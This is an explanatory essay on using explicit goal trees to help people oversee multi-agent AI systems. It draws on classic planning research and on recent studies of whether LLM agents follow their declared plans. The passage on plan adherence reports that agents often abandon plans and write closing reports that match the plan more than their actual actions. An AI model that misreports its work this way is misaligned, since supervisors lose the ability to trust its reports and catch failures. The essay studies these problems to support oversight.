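# Explicit goal trees as a way for people to oversee multi-agent work

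## What a goal tree is and what a supervisor could use it for

A goal tree is a written breakdown of a task. The overall goal is at the root, with subgoals beneath it and smaller subgoals beneath those. The leaves are tasks that a person or a program carries out directly. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built programs around goals and subgoals since the late 1950s. Goal trees have a newer use in oversight, because AI systems now often split one job among several agents and someone has to check the result.

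An agent here is a program in which a language model picks an action (searching the web, editing a file, placing an order), receives the outcome and picks the next. When several agents share a job, an orchestrator, which is either one of the agents or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *E³-Orch* (2026) gives a typical example of an orchestrator prompt. The orchestrator receives the overall task, the results so far and the next milestone. It breaks the milestone into as few subtasks as it can, chooses a model for each, and lists which subtasks must finish before which others can start. Independent subtasks run at the same time. Each worker receives only the text of its own subtask and the outputs that subtask depends on, so it has the overall goal only if the orchestrator included it in the subtask.

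Much of the appeal of a goal tree is that it is short. The supervisor, the person who answers for the outcome, could in principle read everything the agents did, but that is a lot of reading. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed real coding sessions and found a median of 59 actions per session.

### Lists, graphs and trees

Suppose three agents are organising a workshop. One books the venue, one the catering and one the travel. A flat list records only these three tasks and their order.

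A plan graph also records which subtasks need which results. In *OrchDAG* (2025), an arrow from one step to another means that an output of the first is an input of the second. For the workshop, arrows would run from the venue to the catering and the travel, since both of those agents need the address and the date. The arrows must not form a circle, because then no subtask in the circle could start. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) has a prompt for each format, and the main difference is that the graph prompt requires a list of dependencies for every subtask.

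In a goal tree, lines connect each goal to the subgoals that serve it. A line from "run the workshop for under $6,000" down to "book a venue for at most $2,500" means that the venue is for the workshop and that $2,500 is its share of the budget. Each subgoal has one parent. The tree shows the purpose of every task, which a list or a graph can leave out, but it can't record that the travel agent is waiting for an address.

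A decomposition is a way of dividing a task, together with the rule for combining the results. Here the rule is to add the costs. Most goals can be decomposed in many ways, and the organiser could just as well have split this one by day.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957 and described it in the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959). They wanted a program that solved logic problems roughly the way college students did when thinking aloud in the laboratory.

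GPS could work on any problem that a programmer could describe using states and operators. A state is a situation the problem can be in, an operator changes one state into another, and together they make up the problem space. Anderson (1993) illustrates this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 arrangements, connected by the legal moves. This problem space contains every route, good or bad, so it is not yet a goal tree. A goal tree for the same puzzle would have "move all three discs to the right-hand peg" at the root and three subgoals beneath it: "move the two smaller discs out of the way", "move the largest disc across" and "put the two smaller discs back on top".

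GPS produced its subgoals by means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator could not be applied in the current state, the program set a new goal of reaching a state where it could. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives the example of someone at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The difference is more than 2,000 miles, and a flight would remove it. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals, and the same method applies to each.

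The program's goals also make a readable history. In one printed example, GPS had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The solution takes three rewriting steps, and its record has 16 numbered goals. The record shows that the program gave up one approach at Goal 9 because the difference it would have had to remove was no easier than the one it was already working on. It then tried another rule, which worked.

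Newell, Shaw and Simon called the principle that one makes progress by replacing a goal with a set of easier ones only a heuristic, and their article points out that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it. Laird and Rosenbloom also recount that GPS's subroutines worked without information about the higher-level context and would get deeper and deeper into trouble. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's account of the theory as it stood in 1970, already treated means-ends analysis as a special case of a broader kind of search. Subgoals stayed in use longer, and Soar, a later problem-solving architecture, creates them as it runs.

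### What a supervisor could do with the tree

The simplest use of a goal tree is to predict what agents will do. Before work starts, a supervisor can see from the tree that an agent will book a venue and how much it may spend, and can object if a task is missing or unwise. During the work, the supervisor can compare what agents do with the tree and notice, for example, that an agent is buying software licences when the tree includes no such task.

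A tree could also help a supervisor locate an error. If the root goal fails, the supervisor checks the subgoals directly beneath it. If one of those failed, the supervisor checks its subgoals in the same way. If they all succeeded but the goal above them still failed, the fault is in how that goal was divided rather than in the agents' work. In a tree with 125 leaves and five branches at every split, finding a single faulty leaf this way takes about 15 judgements instead of 125. This works only if every node has a requirement clear enough to judge.

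A supervisor can also use the tree to intervene, but has to choose the right level. A supervisor who dislikes the menu should change only the catering leaf, because a correction higher up would throw away good work. If the spending caps are wrong, the supervisor needs to change the split, which affects all three agents, because correcting a single leaf would leave the cause in place. The system in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) faces the same choice when a plan has to change. If the current agents suffice, it edits the plan graph and keeps the completed work.

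### Control structure or description

How useful a goal tree is to a supervisor depends on how it relates to what the agents do. In GPS, the goals determined each next step, because the program took up a goal, evaluated it, chose a method and ran it. But a language model can also write a sensible tree and then work without using it. That tree is only a description for a reader, though on a screen it can look identical to one that controls the work.

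Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often three models followed their own plans on four sets of tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then worked in a generic loop, one action at a time, with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. On three of the task sets (household tasks in a simulated home, web tasks and software repairs), agents kept the plan in 22 to 45 percent of runs for eight of the nine pairings of model and task set, and in 12 percent for the ninth. On the fourth, another set of web tasks, they kept it in 42 to 68 percent of runs.

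Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37 to 50 percent of runs and to plans of six or seven steps in 5 to 21 percent. They kept to hierarchical plans, the ones most like a goal tree, in typically less than 25 percent of runs outside the second set of web tasks. The checker agreed only weakly with human annotators (about as well as the annotators agreed with each other), so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

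Oota and colleagues also used the plans to control the agents' work. In the hierarchical version, an orchestrator handed subgoals to workers in the order of the declared tree. One model's success rate rose from 48 to 84 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on the software repairs. The agents finished every leaf within their step budget in only 30 to 41 percent of the household tasks, though many tasks succeeded anyway. Because the program now guaranteed the order of the work, a supervisor could tell from the tree what would come next, but not how much of the tree the agents would complete.

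Everyday coding work has a gap of the same kind. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a log of actions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 27.7 percent of the planned steps on average. The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into six broad kinds, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would still count as having kept to its plan. Developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code after it left its plan, so leaving the plan was not a bad sign in itself. The closing reports are more worrying for a supervisor, because the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the log. A goal tree could misreport the work in the same way if the agent marks its own goals as done.

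A plan given to an agent only as text still has some influence on what the agent does. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a standard plan helped it resolve more issues and that periodic reminders reduced plan violations. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which is a reason not to enforce a tree merely because it is easy to supervise.

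A supervisor can delete a leaf to test whether a goal tree controls the agents' work or only describes it. No agent receives the deleted task if the tree controls the work, but an agent may still do it if the tree is only a description.

### A workshop that passes every check

Suppose the tree does control the work, and every agent does exactly what its leaf requires. The workshop must cost under $6,000. The orchestrator gives each agent a spending cap, and each agent stays within it.

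| Agent | Cap | Spent | Within its cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | $2,500 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Catering | $2,000 | $1,900 | Yes |
| Travel | $2,200 | $2,100 | Yes |
| Total | $6,700 | $6,400 | |

The last column shows three local checks, each a judgement of one subtask by someone who does not see the rest. A whole-task check compares the combined result with the original goal. Here it fails because $6,400 is not under $6,000. A cross-subtask failure occurs when every subtask passes its local check but the whole task fails.

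The orchestrator, not the agents, made the mistake when it set the caps, before any money was spent. If *v*, *c* and *t* are the three amounts, the caps ensure that *v* + *c* + *t* ≤ 6,700, while the goal requires *v* + *c* + *t* < 6,000. If the agents had spent $2,000, $1,800 and $2,000 under the same caps, the workshop would have cost $5,800 and the error might have gone unnoticed. One successful run is therefore poor evidence that a decomposition is sound.

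The general condition is that correct leaves guarantee the root goal only if the leaf requirements together imply it. Write *L*₁ to *Lₙ* for the leaf requirements, *G* for the root goal and *D* for the background facts that everyone takes for granted. Then the condition is

*L*₁ ∧ *L*₂ ∧ … ∧ *Lₙ* ∧ *D* ⇒ *G*.

The background facts can matter as much as the caps. Caps of $2,200, $1,800 and $1,900 add up to $5,900 and satisfy the condition, provided that venue, catering and travel are the only costs. If the workshop also needs a $150 projector rental, the total can reach $6,050, so the caps no longer guarantee that the condition is met. Tighter caps can also make an acceptable plan fail. A $2,300 venue would now fail its local check even if the whole workshop came to $5,700.

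In a deeper tree, the same condition applies at every split. If every split meets it, completing all the leaves correctly guarantees that the root goal is met. Whoever checks a split has to see the parent goal and all its subgoals together, but not the work done below them. Factored cognition is the proposal that people or machines can do or check hard thinking as many small tasks that each need little context. It depends on someone getting these splits right.

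Requirements engineers work out what a planned system has to do. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, describe how these engineers turn objectives into requirements and assign responsibility for the requirements to agents, which may be humans, devices or software. When an engineer splits a goal into subgoals, they can ask whether the subgoals are enough to achieve the goal or whether it needs another one.

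In multi-agent AI systems, it is less clear whose job this is. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* lists the checks its system runs on a plan graph before work begins: no cycles, valid references, reachable starting points and consistent dependencies. A plan graph for the workshop could pass all four even if its caps added up to $6,700. The orchestrator prompt in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) includes an instruction to treat intermediate results as ground truth and to create no verification tasks without a clear error signal. Three receipts, each under its own cap, give no such signal. That system's separate evaluator audits results, but it would catch the overspend only if it compared the total with the $6,000 limit.

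When the requirements are amounts of money, checking them takes only simple addition. If the root goal is a fair summary of a hundred studies, or a safe change to a payment system, nobody can write the leaf requirements that exactly, so someone has to judge whether the parts are enough. A supervisor who can see the tree might judge that well, or might see that every leaf is marked as passed and check no further. Do people who can see a goal tree predict, check and correct agents' work better than people who cannot? When does the tree hide a failure that arises between its parts?

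## The Sussman anomaly and subgoals that undo each other

The Sussman anomaly is a planning puzzle that exposed a weakness in the planning programs of the early 1970s. Gerald Sussman described it in his doctoral research on HACKER, a program that wrote plans and then debugged them. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The planner may move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. It has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

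The natural goal tree has the tower at its root and two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". This looks like a better split than the spending caps in the workshop example, because the two subgoals together are exactly the root goal. But a planner that finishes one subgoal before it takes up the next still gets into trouble. If it begins with "A on B", the work goes like this:

| Move | Position afterwards | A on B? | B on C? |
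|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A, B alone | No | No |
| 1. C to the table | All three on the table | No | No |
| 2. A onto B | A on B, C alone | Yes | No |
| 3. A to the table | All three on the table | No | No |
| 4. B onto C | B on C, A alone | No | Yes |
| 5. A onto B | A on B on C | Yes | Yes |

The planner achieves the first subgoal in two moves. But B can't move while A is on top of it, so the planner has to take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal. Three moves would have been enough: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Beginning with "B on C" is worse because the planner puts B on C while C is still on A, then has to take the stack apart to get at A. If it keeps to one subgoal at a time, this order takes seven moves in total.

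A supervisor who saw only the two subgoals would miss this. Suppose they check each subgoal when the planner first reports it finished. "A on B" passes after move 2 and "B on C" passes after move 4. Both leaves are now ticked, but A is on the table. This is a cross-subtask failure caused by timing, since each subgoal was true at some point but the goal needs both to be true at once. The rule that correct leaves guarantee the root goal holds only if every leaf is still true at the end. So a supervisor has to check the leaves again when all the work is done, or check the tower itself.

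With blocks, wasted moves are easy to remove from a plan. *BLOCKS WORLD*, a set of lecture notes from Cardiff University, lists the five-move solution as ten operations (picking up a block and putting it down count separately) and strikes out the ones that cancel, which leaves the three-move plan. This works because putting A on B and taking it off again changes nothing. If the first subgoal had been to email customers a price list and the second to change the prices, the emails could not be recalled afterwards.

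The puzzle is easy for a program that considers the whole tower. The difficulty comes from how the planner divides the task. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan for a blocks problem is hard in general, but not because of interactions like Sussman's. The hard cases contain what they call deadlocks, and without a deadlock a simple hill-climbing strategy finds a shortest plan. The anomaly has no deadlock, since each block needs to move only once.

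Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes* points out that in the short plan, the first and last steps serve "A on B" and the middle ones serve "B on C". Neither subgoal can therefore be a self-contained job. Splitting the goal into "C on the table", "B on C" and "A on B", in that order, would avoid this, because each subgoal takes one move and none disturbs the others. But choosing that split requires more or less solving the puzzle first.

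### NOAH and its critics

Earl Sacerdoti addressed this problem by delaying the choice of order. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) introduced the procedural net, a plan whose actions are only partly ordered. His program NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies) left subgoals unordered at first and added an ordering when it found a reason for one. NOAH's major goal, according to Sacerdoti's thesis, *A Structure for Plans and Behavior* (1975), was to store expertise about a kind of task and pass it on to a person working with the system.

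NOAH alternated between expanding every goal into more detail and running procedures called critics, which checked the whole net for conflicts between branches. On the blocks puzzle, "A on B" expands into clearing A, clearing B and moving A onto B. "B on C" expands into clearing B, clearing C and moving B onto C. Moving A onto B would cover B, which the other branch still has to move, so a critic puts B's move first. In the next round, clearing A expands into taking C off it. Moving B onto C would cover C, so the critic puts C's move before B's. Another critic removes duplicate preparations, such as one of the two steps for clearing B, which leaves the three-move plan.

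The critics detected the conflict by comparing the effects of actions across the whole net. A person reading either branch alone would find no mistake in it.

Austin Tate built a planner called NONLIN at Edinburgh, based on NOAH. *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* (Tate, 1983) later described two flaws in NOAH's critics. When two actions clashed, NOAH tried only one of the two possible orders, so it could miss a plan that needed the other. It also treated every effect of an action as important, so it "corrected" many clashes that made no difference to the outcome, which ruled out a large class of solvable problems. The trouble was worst in realistic domains, where each action has many side effects.

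NONLIN kept a table of which facts had to be true at which points in the plan, and which actions could make them true. It ignored any clash that didn't affect one of those facts. Anyone who designs a display of conflicts between agents' subtasks faces the same choice about what to ignore, because a display that flags every side effect will mostly flag harmless ones.

### Causal links and threats

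Later planners recorded the same information as causal links. A causal link consists of a step that supplies a condition, a later step that needs it, and the condition itself. A threat is another step that would destroy the condition and could come between those two steps. The planner handles a threat by placing that step before the one that supplies the condition or after the one that needs it.

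To draw the links for the three-move plan, planners treat the starting position as a step that supplies everything true at the outset, and the goal as a last step that needs "A on B" and "B on C". The important links are:

- The start supplies "C is clear" to the move of C to the table.
- The start supplies "B is clear" to the move of B onto C.
- The move of C to the table supplies "A is clear" to the move of A onto B.
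- The move of B onto C supplies "B on C" to the goal, and the move of A onto B supplies "A on B".

The other links carry facts that are true from the start and that no other move disturbs. There are two threats. Moving B onto C would cover C, so it has to wait until C has moved. Moving A onto B would cover B, so it has to wait until B has moved. Resolving both threats leaves only one possible order.

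Only one of these links connects two moves. Moving C clears A so that A can be moved, and both moves belong to the "A on B" branch. A plan graph that records only which results each subtask needs would therefore have a single arrow, and B's move would look independent. Three orders fit that graph, but two of them fail, because C can't move if B is put on it first, and B can't move if A is put on it first. An orchestrator that runs independent subtasks at the same time might give the two branches to two agents, and success would then depend on the agents' timing.

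Tate's language for describing tasks treated the person or program in charge of an operation as a manager. It distinguished "supervised" conditions, which the manager brings about through actions under their own control, from "unsupervised" ones, which depend on others. For example, an agent told to put B on C needs B to stay clear but can't stop another agent from covering it. A supervisor of several agents most needs to see these unsupervised conditions, but a list of each agent's subgoals leaves them out.

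### Stored methods for dividing tasks

NOAH and NONLIN were early examples of hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which stored methods divide tasks into subtasks. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined this kind of planning precisely. Primitive tasks are the leaves, and every other task needs a method that pairs it with a network of subtasks. The network also contains constraints on the order of the subtasks and on what must be true before, after or between them. The planner keeps replacing tasks with the networks from their methods until only primitive tasks are left, then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

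One of their examples is a trip from Washington to Las Vegas. The network has four tasks: go there, get rich, see a show and go home. The middle two can come in either order unless the traveller adds a constraint, such as getting rich before seeing the show. One method for going from one city to another is to rent a car and then drive.

Methods also limit what a planner may do. If a planner accepts any sequence of actions that gets someone to New York, its plan might require a traveller without a driving licence to learn to drive. An HTN planner accepts only plans that its methods can produce, so the person who writes the driving method can require that the driver already has a licence. People can therefore control many plans at once by approving the methods.

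It doesn't settle whether the methods can produce a working plan. Erol and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A program can eventually find a plan by trying more and more divisions if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. The question remains undecidable even when the world has finitely many states and no method has more than two subtasks.

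The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings of letters. A method can represent such a rule because it replaces one task with others, as the rule replaces one symbol with others. Erol and colleagues turned each of two grammars into a task and let the steps of the two tasks interleave. Constraints make the tasks take turns, so that the second has to match each letter the first produces. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. The undecidability comes from the interleaving, since either task would be manageable alone.

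Several restrictions make the question decidable:

- No task can turn up again among its own subtasks, at any depth. Manufacturing often fits this, since a factory makes the components first and then assembles them.
- Every network, including the one at the top, puts its tasks in a fixed sequence, so one task finishes completely before the next begins.
- Each network has at most one task that still needs dividing, with a fixed place in the order relative to all the others.

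Decidable problems can still take far too long to solve. With fixed sequences and no variables, the known method needs exponential time. If the tasks are also all primitive, a program can check the plan in polynomial time by running through the steps.

That helps a supervisor who is inspecting a finished plan, because the undecidability result concerns everything a set of methods could produce. But if the top level of the blocks puzzle still consists of "A on B" and "B on C", the restriction to fixed sequences forbids the interleaving that the three-move plan needs.

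### Approving the upper levels of a tree

A supervisor of a large tree would like to approve the top few levels and leave the rest to the agents. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, defined a property that would justify this. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, a planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one without changing the abstract solution. They studied hierarchies in which the upper level leaves out some of the preconditions of actions and the lower level adds the steps that satisfy them.

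The blocks puzzle shows how the property can fail. If the upper level ignores the rule that a block must be clear before it moves, an abstract plan to move B onto C and then A onto B looks as good as one with the same moves in reverse order. The first plan needs only one extra move, at the beginning, but the second can't become a detailed plan without undoing its own first step. A supervisor who sees only the upper level can't tell which one to approve.

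Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice" in a longer report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a later planner, likewise concludes that designers can rarely guarantee it in actual planning domains. Bacchus and Yang did find sufficient conditions for the property that are quick to check, so a program can establish it in advance for some hierarchies.

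For hierarchies without the property, they assume that each plan has some probability *p* of being refinable to the next level, independently of the others. If *p* = 0.8, and the approved plan and its successors on the next three levels all have to be refinable, the chance of success with one candidate at each level is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With two candidates for every refinement, the chance rises to about 75 percent, though the planner may have to discard some work. More candidates can't raise it above 80 percent, because the approved plan itself has a 20 percent chance of not being refinable.

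Their analysis also shows how much less a planner has to search when the parts of a plan are independent. Suppose a plan has three gaps to fill, each gap takes four steps, and there are three options at every step. If the planner can fill the gaps separately, it has at most 3 × 3⁴ = 243 sequences to try, but if the gaps interact so strongly that it has to solve them together, it has up to 3¹² = 531,441.

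Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe looked for guarantees about a particular high-level plan instead of a whole hierarchy. They describe a high-level action by the set of states an agent could reach through the different ways of carrying it out. Suppose a courier with $50 has to cross a city and buy a $30 medicine within an hour. A taxi takes 20 minutes and costs $40, and a bus takes 50 minutes and costs $3. "Cross the city" can end with the courier across the city after 20 minutes with $10, or after 50 minutes with $47. The second outcome leaves enough time and money to buy the medicine, so a supervisor can approve "cross the city, then buy the medicine" without knowing about the bus.

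The exact set of reachable states is often too large to work out, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set includes every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The pessimistic set includes only states that are certainly reachable. If the pessimistic set for the whole plan contains a goal state, some way of carrying out the plan is sure to work. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the plan is sure to fail. Otherwise the planner has to look at the plan in more detail. For example, "Crossing takes at least 20 minutes and costs at least $3" is a sound optimistic description, and the planner can use it to reject plans. It can't use it to approve one, because no single way of crossing is both that fast and that cheap.

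Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, extended this approach to robot movement, where the aim is to find the lowest-cost plan. They give two conditions under which refining and pruning never lose the best detailed plan. The bounds on cost must be correct, and every detailed way of carrying out an action must appear under at least one of its refinements. They object that many other planners' guarantees hold only relative to the abstraction they start from. A supervisor could face the same limitation with a goal tree, because a plan proven to be the best in the tree may still be worse than one the tree left out.

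Marthi, Russell and Wolfe call their approach "angelic" because it assumes that the agent will choose whichever options make the plan succeed. If the courier is a separate agent that prefers to be fast, it takes the taxi and can't pay for the medicine. The approved plan was sound, but the guarantee was only that a good way to carry it out existed.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) sets out a stricter relation between levels, under which a planner can refine each high-level action independently and without backtracking. This requires a bisimulation between the levels, which means roughly that whatever is possible at one level has a match at the other, and that this stays true after every action. "Cross the city" doesn't qualify, because the courier can buy the medicine after crossing one way but not the other. Whoever draws the tree would have to show the taxi and the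 bus as separate options at the upper level.

*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) deals with actions whose outcomes the agent can't fully control. It proves, under a further constraint, that an agent able to carry out a high-level program can also carry out some detailed version of it. The theorem excludes programs with concurrent parts, so it doesn't apply to agents that work at the same time.

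A supervisor without any of these guarantees can still read the lower levels selectively, looking for conditions that one branch relies on and another could destroy. The blocks puzzle has only two such conditions: B and C must each stay clear until they are moved.

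## How a Soar fighter pilot explained its actions

The planners that solved the blocks puzzle finished a plan before any block moved. Planning everything in advance rarely works in air combat, because a single turn by an opponent can make the details of a plan useless. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California built TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot that sets its subgoals as it flies. The US military wanted such pilots for training exercises too large to staff with people. In November 1994, TacAir-Soar pilots flew in an exercise with about 2,000 vehicles, soldiers and missiles, most of them simulated. More than once, they shot down human pilots in flight simulators.

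After a real mission, pilots have to explain at a debriefing what they did and why. Officers wanted the same from a simulated pilot before they trusted it. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explains the actions of the simulated pilot TacAir-Soar.

The language models that Oota and colleagues tested often didn't follow their own plans. TacAir-Soar's goal hierarchy did control the aircraft, but it didn't explain the pilot's decisions well enough for an instructor to judge them.

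### How Soar creates a subgoal

TacAir-Soar runs on Soar, a general problem-solving program that stores all its knowledge as rules with conditions and actions. Soar works in a cycle:

1. **Propose.** Rules that match the current situation propose operators from the current problem space.
2. **Select.** Other rules add preferences, such as "turning left is better than turning right", and a fixed procedure uses these to choose an operator.
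3. **Apply.** Further rules carry out the operator by changing the program's internal state or sending a command to the aircraft.
4. **Reach an impasse.** Sometimes the rules can't settle on one operator, or they settle on one that no rule can carry out directly. Either situation is an impasse.
5. **Create a subgoal.** Soar sets the subgoal of resolving the impasse. The subgoal has its own state and problem space, and the cycle starts again inside it.
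6. **Return the result.** Once the subgoal has produced what was missing, Soar passes the result up to the parent goal and deletes the subgoal.
7. **Store a new rule.** Soar works out which facts in the parent's state the result depended on. It makes them the conditions of a new rule, whose action is the result. This is called chunking, and the new rule is a chunk. When a similar situation comes up, the chunk can supply the result at once, with no impasse.

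Like Soar, the General Problem Solver set a new goal when it could not apply an operator. Soar also sets one when it cannot make a choice, so a subgoal may exist only to decide between two options.

Suppose a TacAir-Soar pilot is protecting its base and has decided to intercept two enemy aircraft. At one point its hierarchy looks like this:

| Operator | Purpose | Why it needs a subgoal |
|---|---|---|
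| execute-mission | Protect the base for a set time | The time isn't up |
| intercept | Destroy the enemy aircraft or chase them away | They are still there |
| employ-missile | Attack with a missile | The pilot isn't in a firing position |
| get-missile-LAR | Reach a firing position | The pilot hasn't reached it |
| cut-to-LS | Gain sideways distance from the enemy's line of flight | The aircraft has to turn |
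| just-turn | Turn to a new heading | It needs none, and sends the command |

When the aircraft has gained enough sideways distance, Soar ends cut-to-LS, deletes the subgoal beneath it and selects an operator that keeps the distance steady. If the enemy aircraft flee, Soar ends the intercept and deletes everything below it.

This is one path through a goal tree. It includes the operator in progress at each level, but not the alternatives or later operators. A supervisor can see what the pilot is doing and which larger goal that serves, but has no full tree to approve before take-off.

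### What the hierarchy left out

Windows beside the simulator's map displayed each pilot's active goals. An instructor could tell from them that a pilot was using its weapons as part of an intercept. To judge the decision to fire, the instructor also had to know why the pilot attacked at that moment and whether it had established that the other aircraft was hostile. The goal hierarchy didn't include this information, because it was in the conditions of the rules.

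Showing the instructor which rules fired is unlikely to explain the pilot's actions well. More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run, and Johnson points out that earlier attempts to explain programs this way had tended to fail. A trace of rules is full of details about how the programmers implemented the system. It also leaves out facts about the subject, such as what a missile needs in order to hit, and the designers' reasons for writing the rules as they did.

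A Soar program can't inspect its own rules, so TacAir-Soar couldn't look up a rule's conditions after acting on it. Soar's designers chose this limit because people also have trouble observing how their own memory works.

The hierarchy could also mislead a reader. Soar allows only one active hierarchy at a time, but a pilot often has two unrelated jobs, such as reaching a firing position and working out what an opponent's manoeuvre means. TacAir-Soar's programmers put the second job at the bottom of the first job's hierarchy. "Interpret the manoeuvre" could therefore appear beneath "just-turn", although it did not help the aircraft turn. This arrangement also interfered with the work, because a change higher in the hierarchy would delete the interpretation along with the turn.

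### Rerunning a decision with one fact removed

Johnson illustrates Debrief with a short mission. A fighter is patrolling in a loop when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A friendly aircraft that scans the airspace confirms that the unknown aircraft is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol. Afterwards, a user opens Debrief, reads a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

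Debrief's answer depends on records made during the flight. A developer first lists the parts of the pilot's state that matter for explanation and marks the operators that users may ask about. Each time the pilot applies a marked operator, Debrief records the event and any changes in the state since the last recorded event. It stores these records as chunks, several hundred in a typical run, and can later use them to rebuild the pilot's state at any recorded decision.

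To explain the attack, Debrief rebuilds the state in which the pilot chose an operator called employ-weapons. It then reruns the pilot's decision process from that state, disconnected from the simulated aircraft. The first run checks whether the pilot still chooses employ-weapons. If the pilot doesn't, the operator may have changed the state before Debrief recorded it, so Debrief looks for a suitable state between the recorded one and the one before it.

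Debrief then experiments by removing one attribute from the state and running the decision again. If the pilot now chooses a different operator, the attribute mattered. When an attribute is an object with attributes of its own, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tests those in the same way. Debrief ran seven simulations of altered states for the employ-weapons decision. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which of its attributes did.

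Seven is a small number because Soar learns from each simulation. The first run produced a chunk with these conditions:

- The enemy aircraft was the main threat.
- The pilot had contact with it.
- The pilot knew it was hostile.
- The rules of engagement allowed an attack.
- The pilot had chosen a path for the intercept.

Although a programmer can read these conditions, Debrief can't and has to find them by experiment. The chunk still saves work, because Debrief needs a full simulation only when the altered state no longer matches a chunk. If Debrief removes an irrelevant fact, such as the amount of fuel left, all the conditions still hold and the chunk immediately produces the result that the pilot would attack. When a user asks about a similar attack later, Debrief may be able to answer most of the question from stored chunks.

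The user gets the reasons, and also an action the pilot would have taken in a slightly different situation: flying towards the enemy aircraft to reduce the distance. This helps the user predict the pilot's behavior, because it gives some idea of what would change its decision. The user can also question the reasons, for example by asking why the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief answers that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had received confirmation from the friendly radar aircraft.

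Debrief tests a supposed cause by changing it and checking whether the same decision process reaches a different decision. This gives its explanations an advantage over reasons that a language model writes after the fact, which may not reflect what produced the action.

However, Debrief may find nothing to remove when the pilot acts because something is absent, such as a friendly aircraft near the target. Soar programmers can get around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". The pilot may also work out a deleted fact again during the simulation, so Debrief has to check for facts that reappear.

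A test that removes one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter when either of two would be enough on its own. Suppose the rules had allowed an attack after either electronic identification or confirmation from the radar aircraft, and the pilot had both. Removing either one would leave the decision unchanged, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Finding the real rule would require removing both together. Testing *n* facts takes *n* single removals, but testing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 20 facts, that is 20 single removals and 190 pairs.

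Debrief could describe or explain 66 kinds of event in fights between one fighter and one or two opponents. During development, Johnson tested it with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots. They found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, and didn't much mind the clumsy English. They often wanted to challenge statements in the explanations, so Johnson let users ask about the simulated pilot's beliefs.

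Johnson reports that the explanations built confidence in the simulated pilot, but confidence is useful to a supervisor only if the pilot's decisions justify it. The trials didn't measure whether explanations helped anyone find a mistake, and Johnson doesn't give the number of pilots or compare them with a group that had no explanations.

### Full Spectrum Command and missing reasons

Full Spectrum Command was a training game for US Army officers learning to command a company of about 120 soldiers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how the game turned an officer's orders into the actions of individual soldiers. An officer might order a platoon to clear a building. The program divided this into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then divided the assault into floors and the floors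 into rooms. A squad took each floor, and a team of about four soldiers took each room.

After a mission, the officer could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon, covering its task, progress, division into squads, casualties and ammunition. An answer might be that the platoon was clearing a building, with one squad securing the perimeter and another waiting to begin the assault.

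All this came from the task hierarchy and the mission log. The game could not tell an officer why the perimeter had to come first, because the programmers had stored the order of the two steps but no reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues considered writing a reason into every task but thought this would take too much work. They preferred a planner that would build the tasks from basic principles, so that the behaviour and its explanation came from the same source. The causal links in the blocks puzzle are reasons of this kind.

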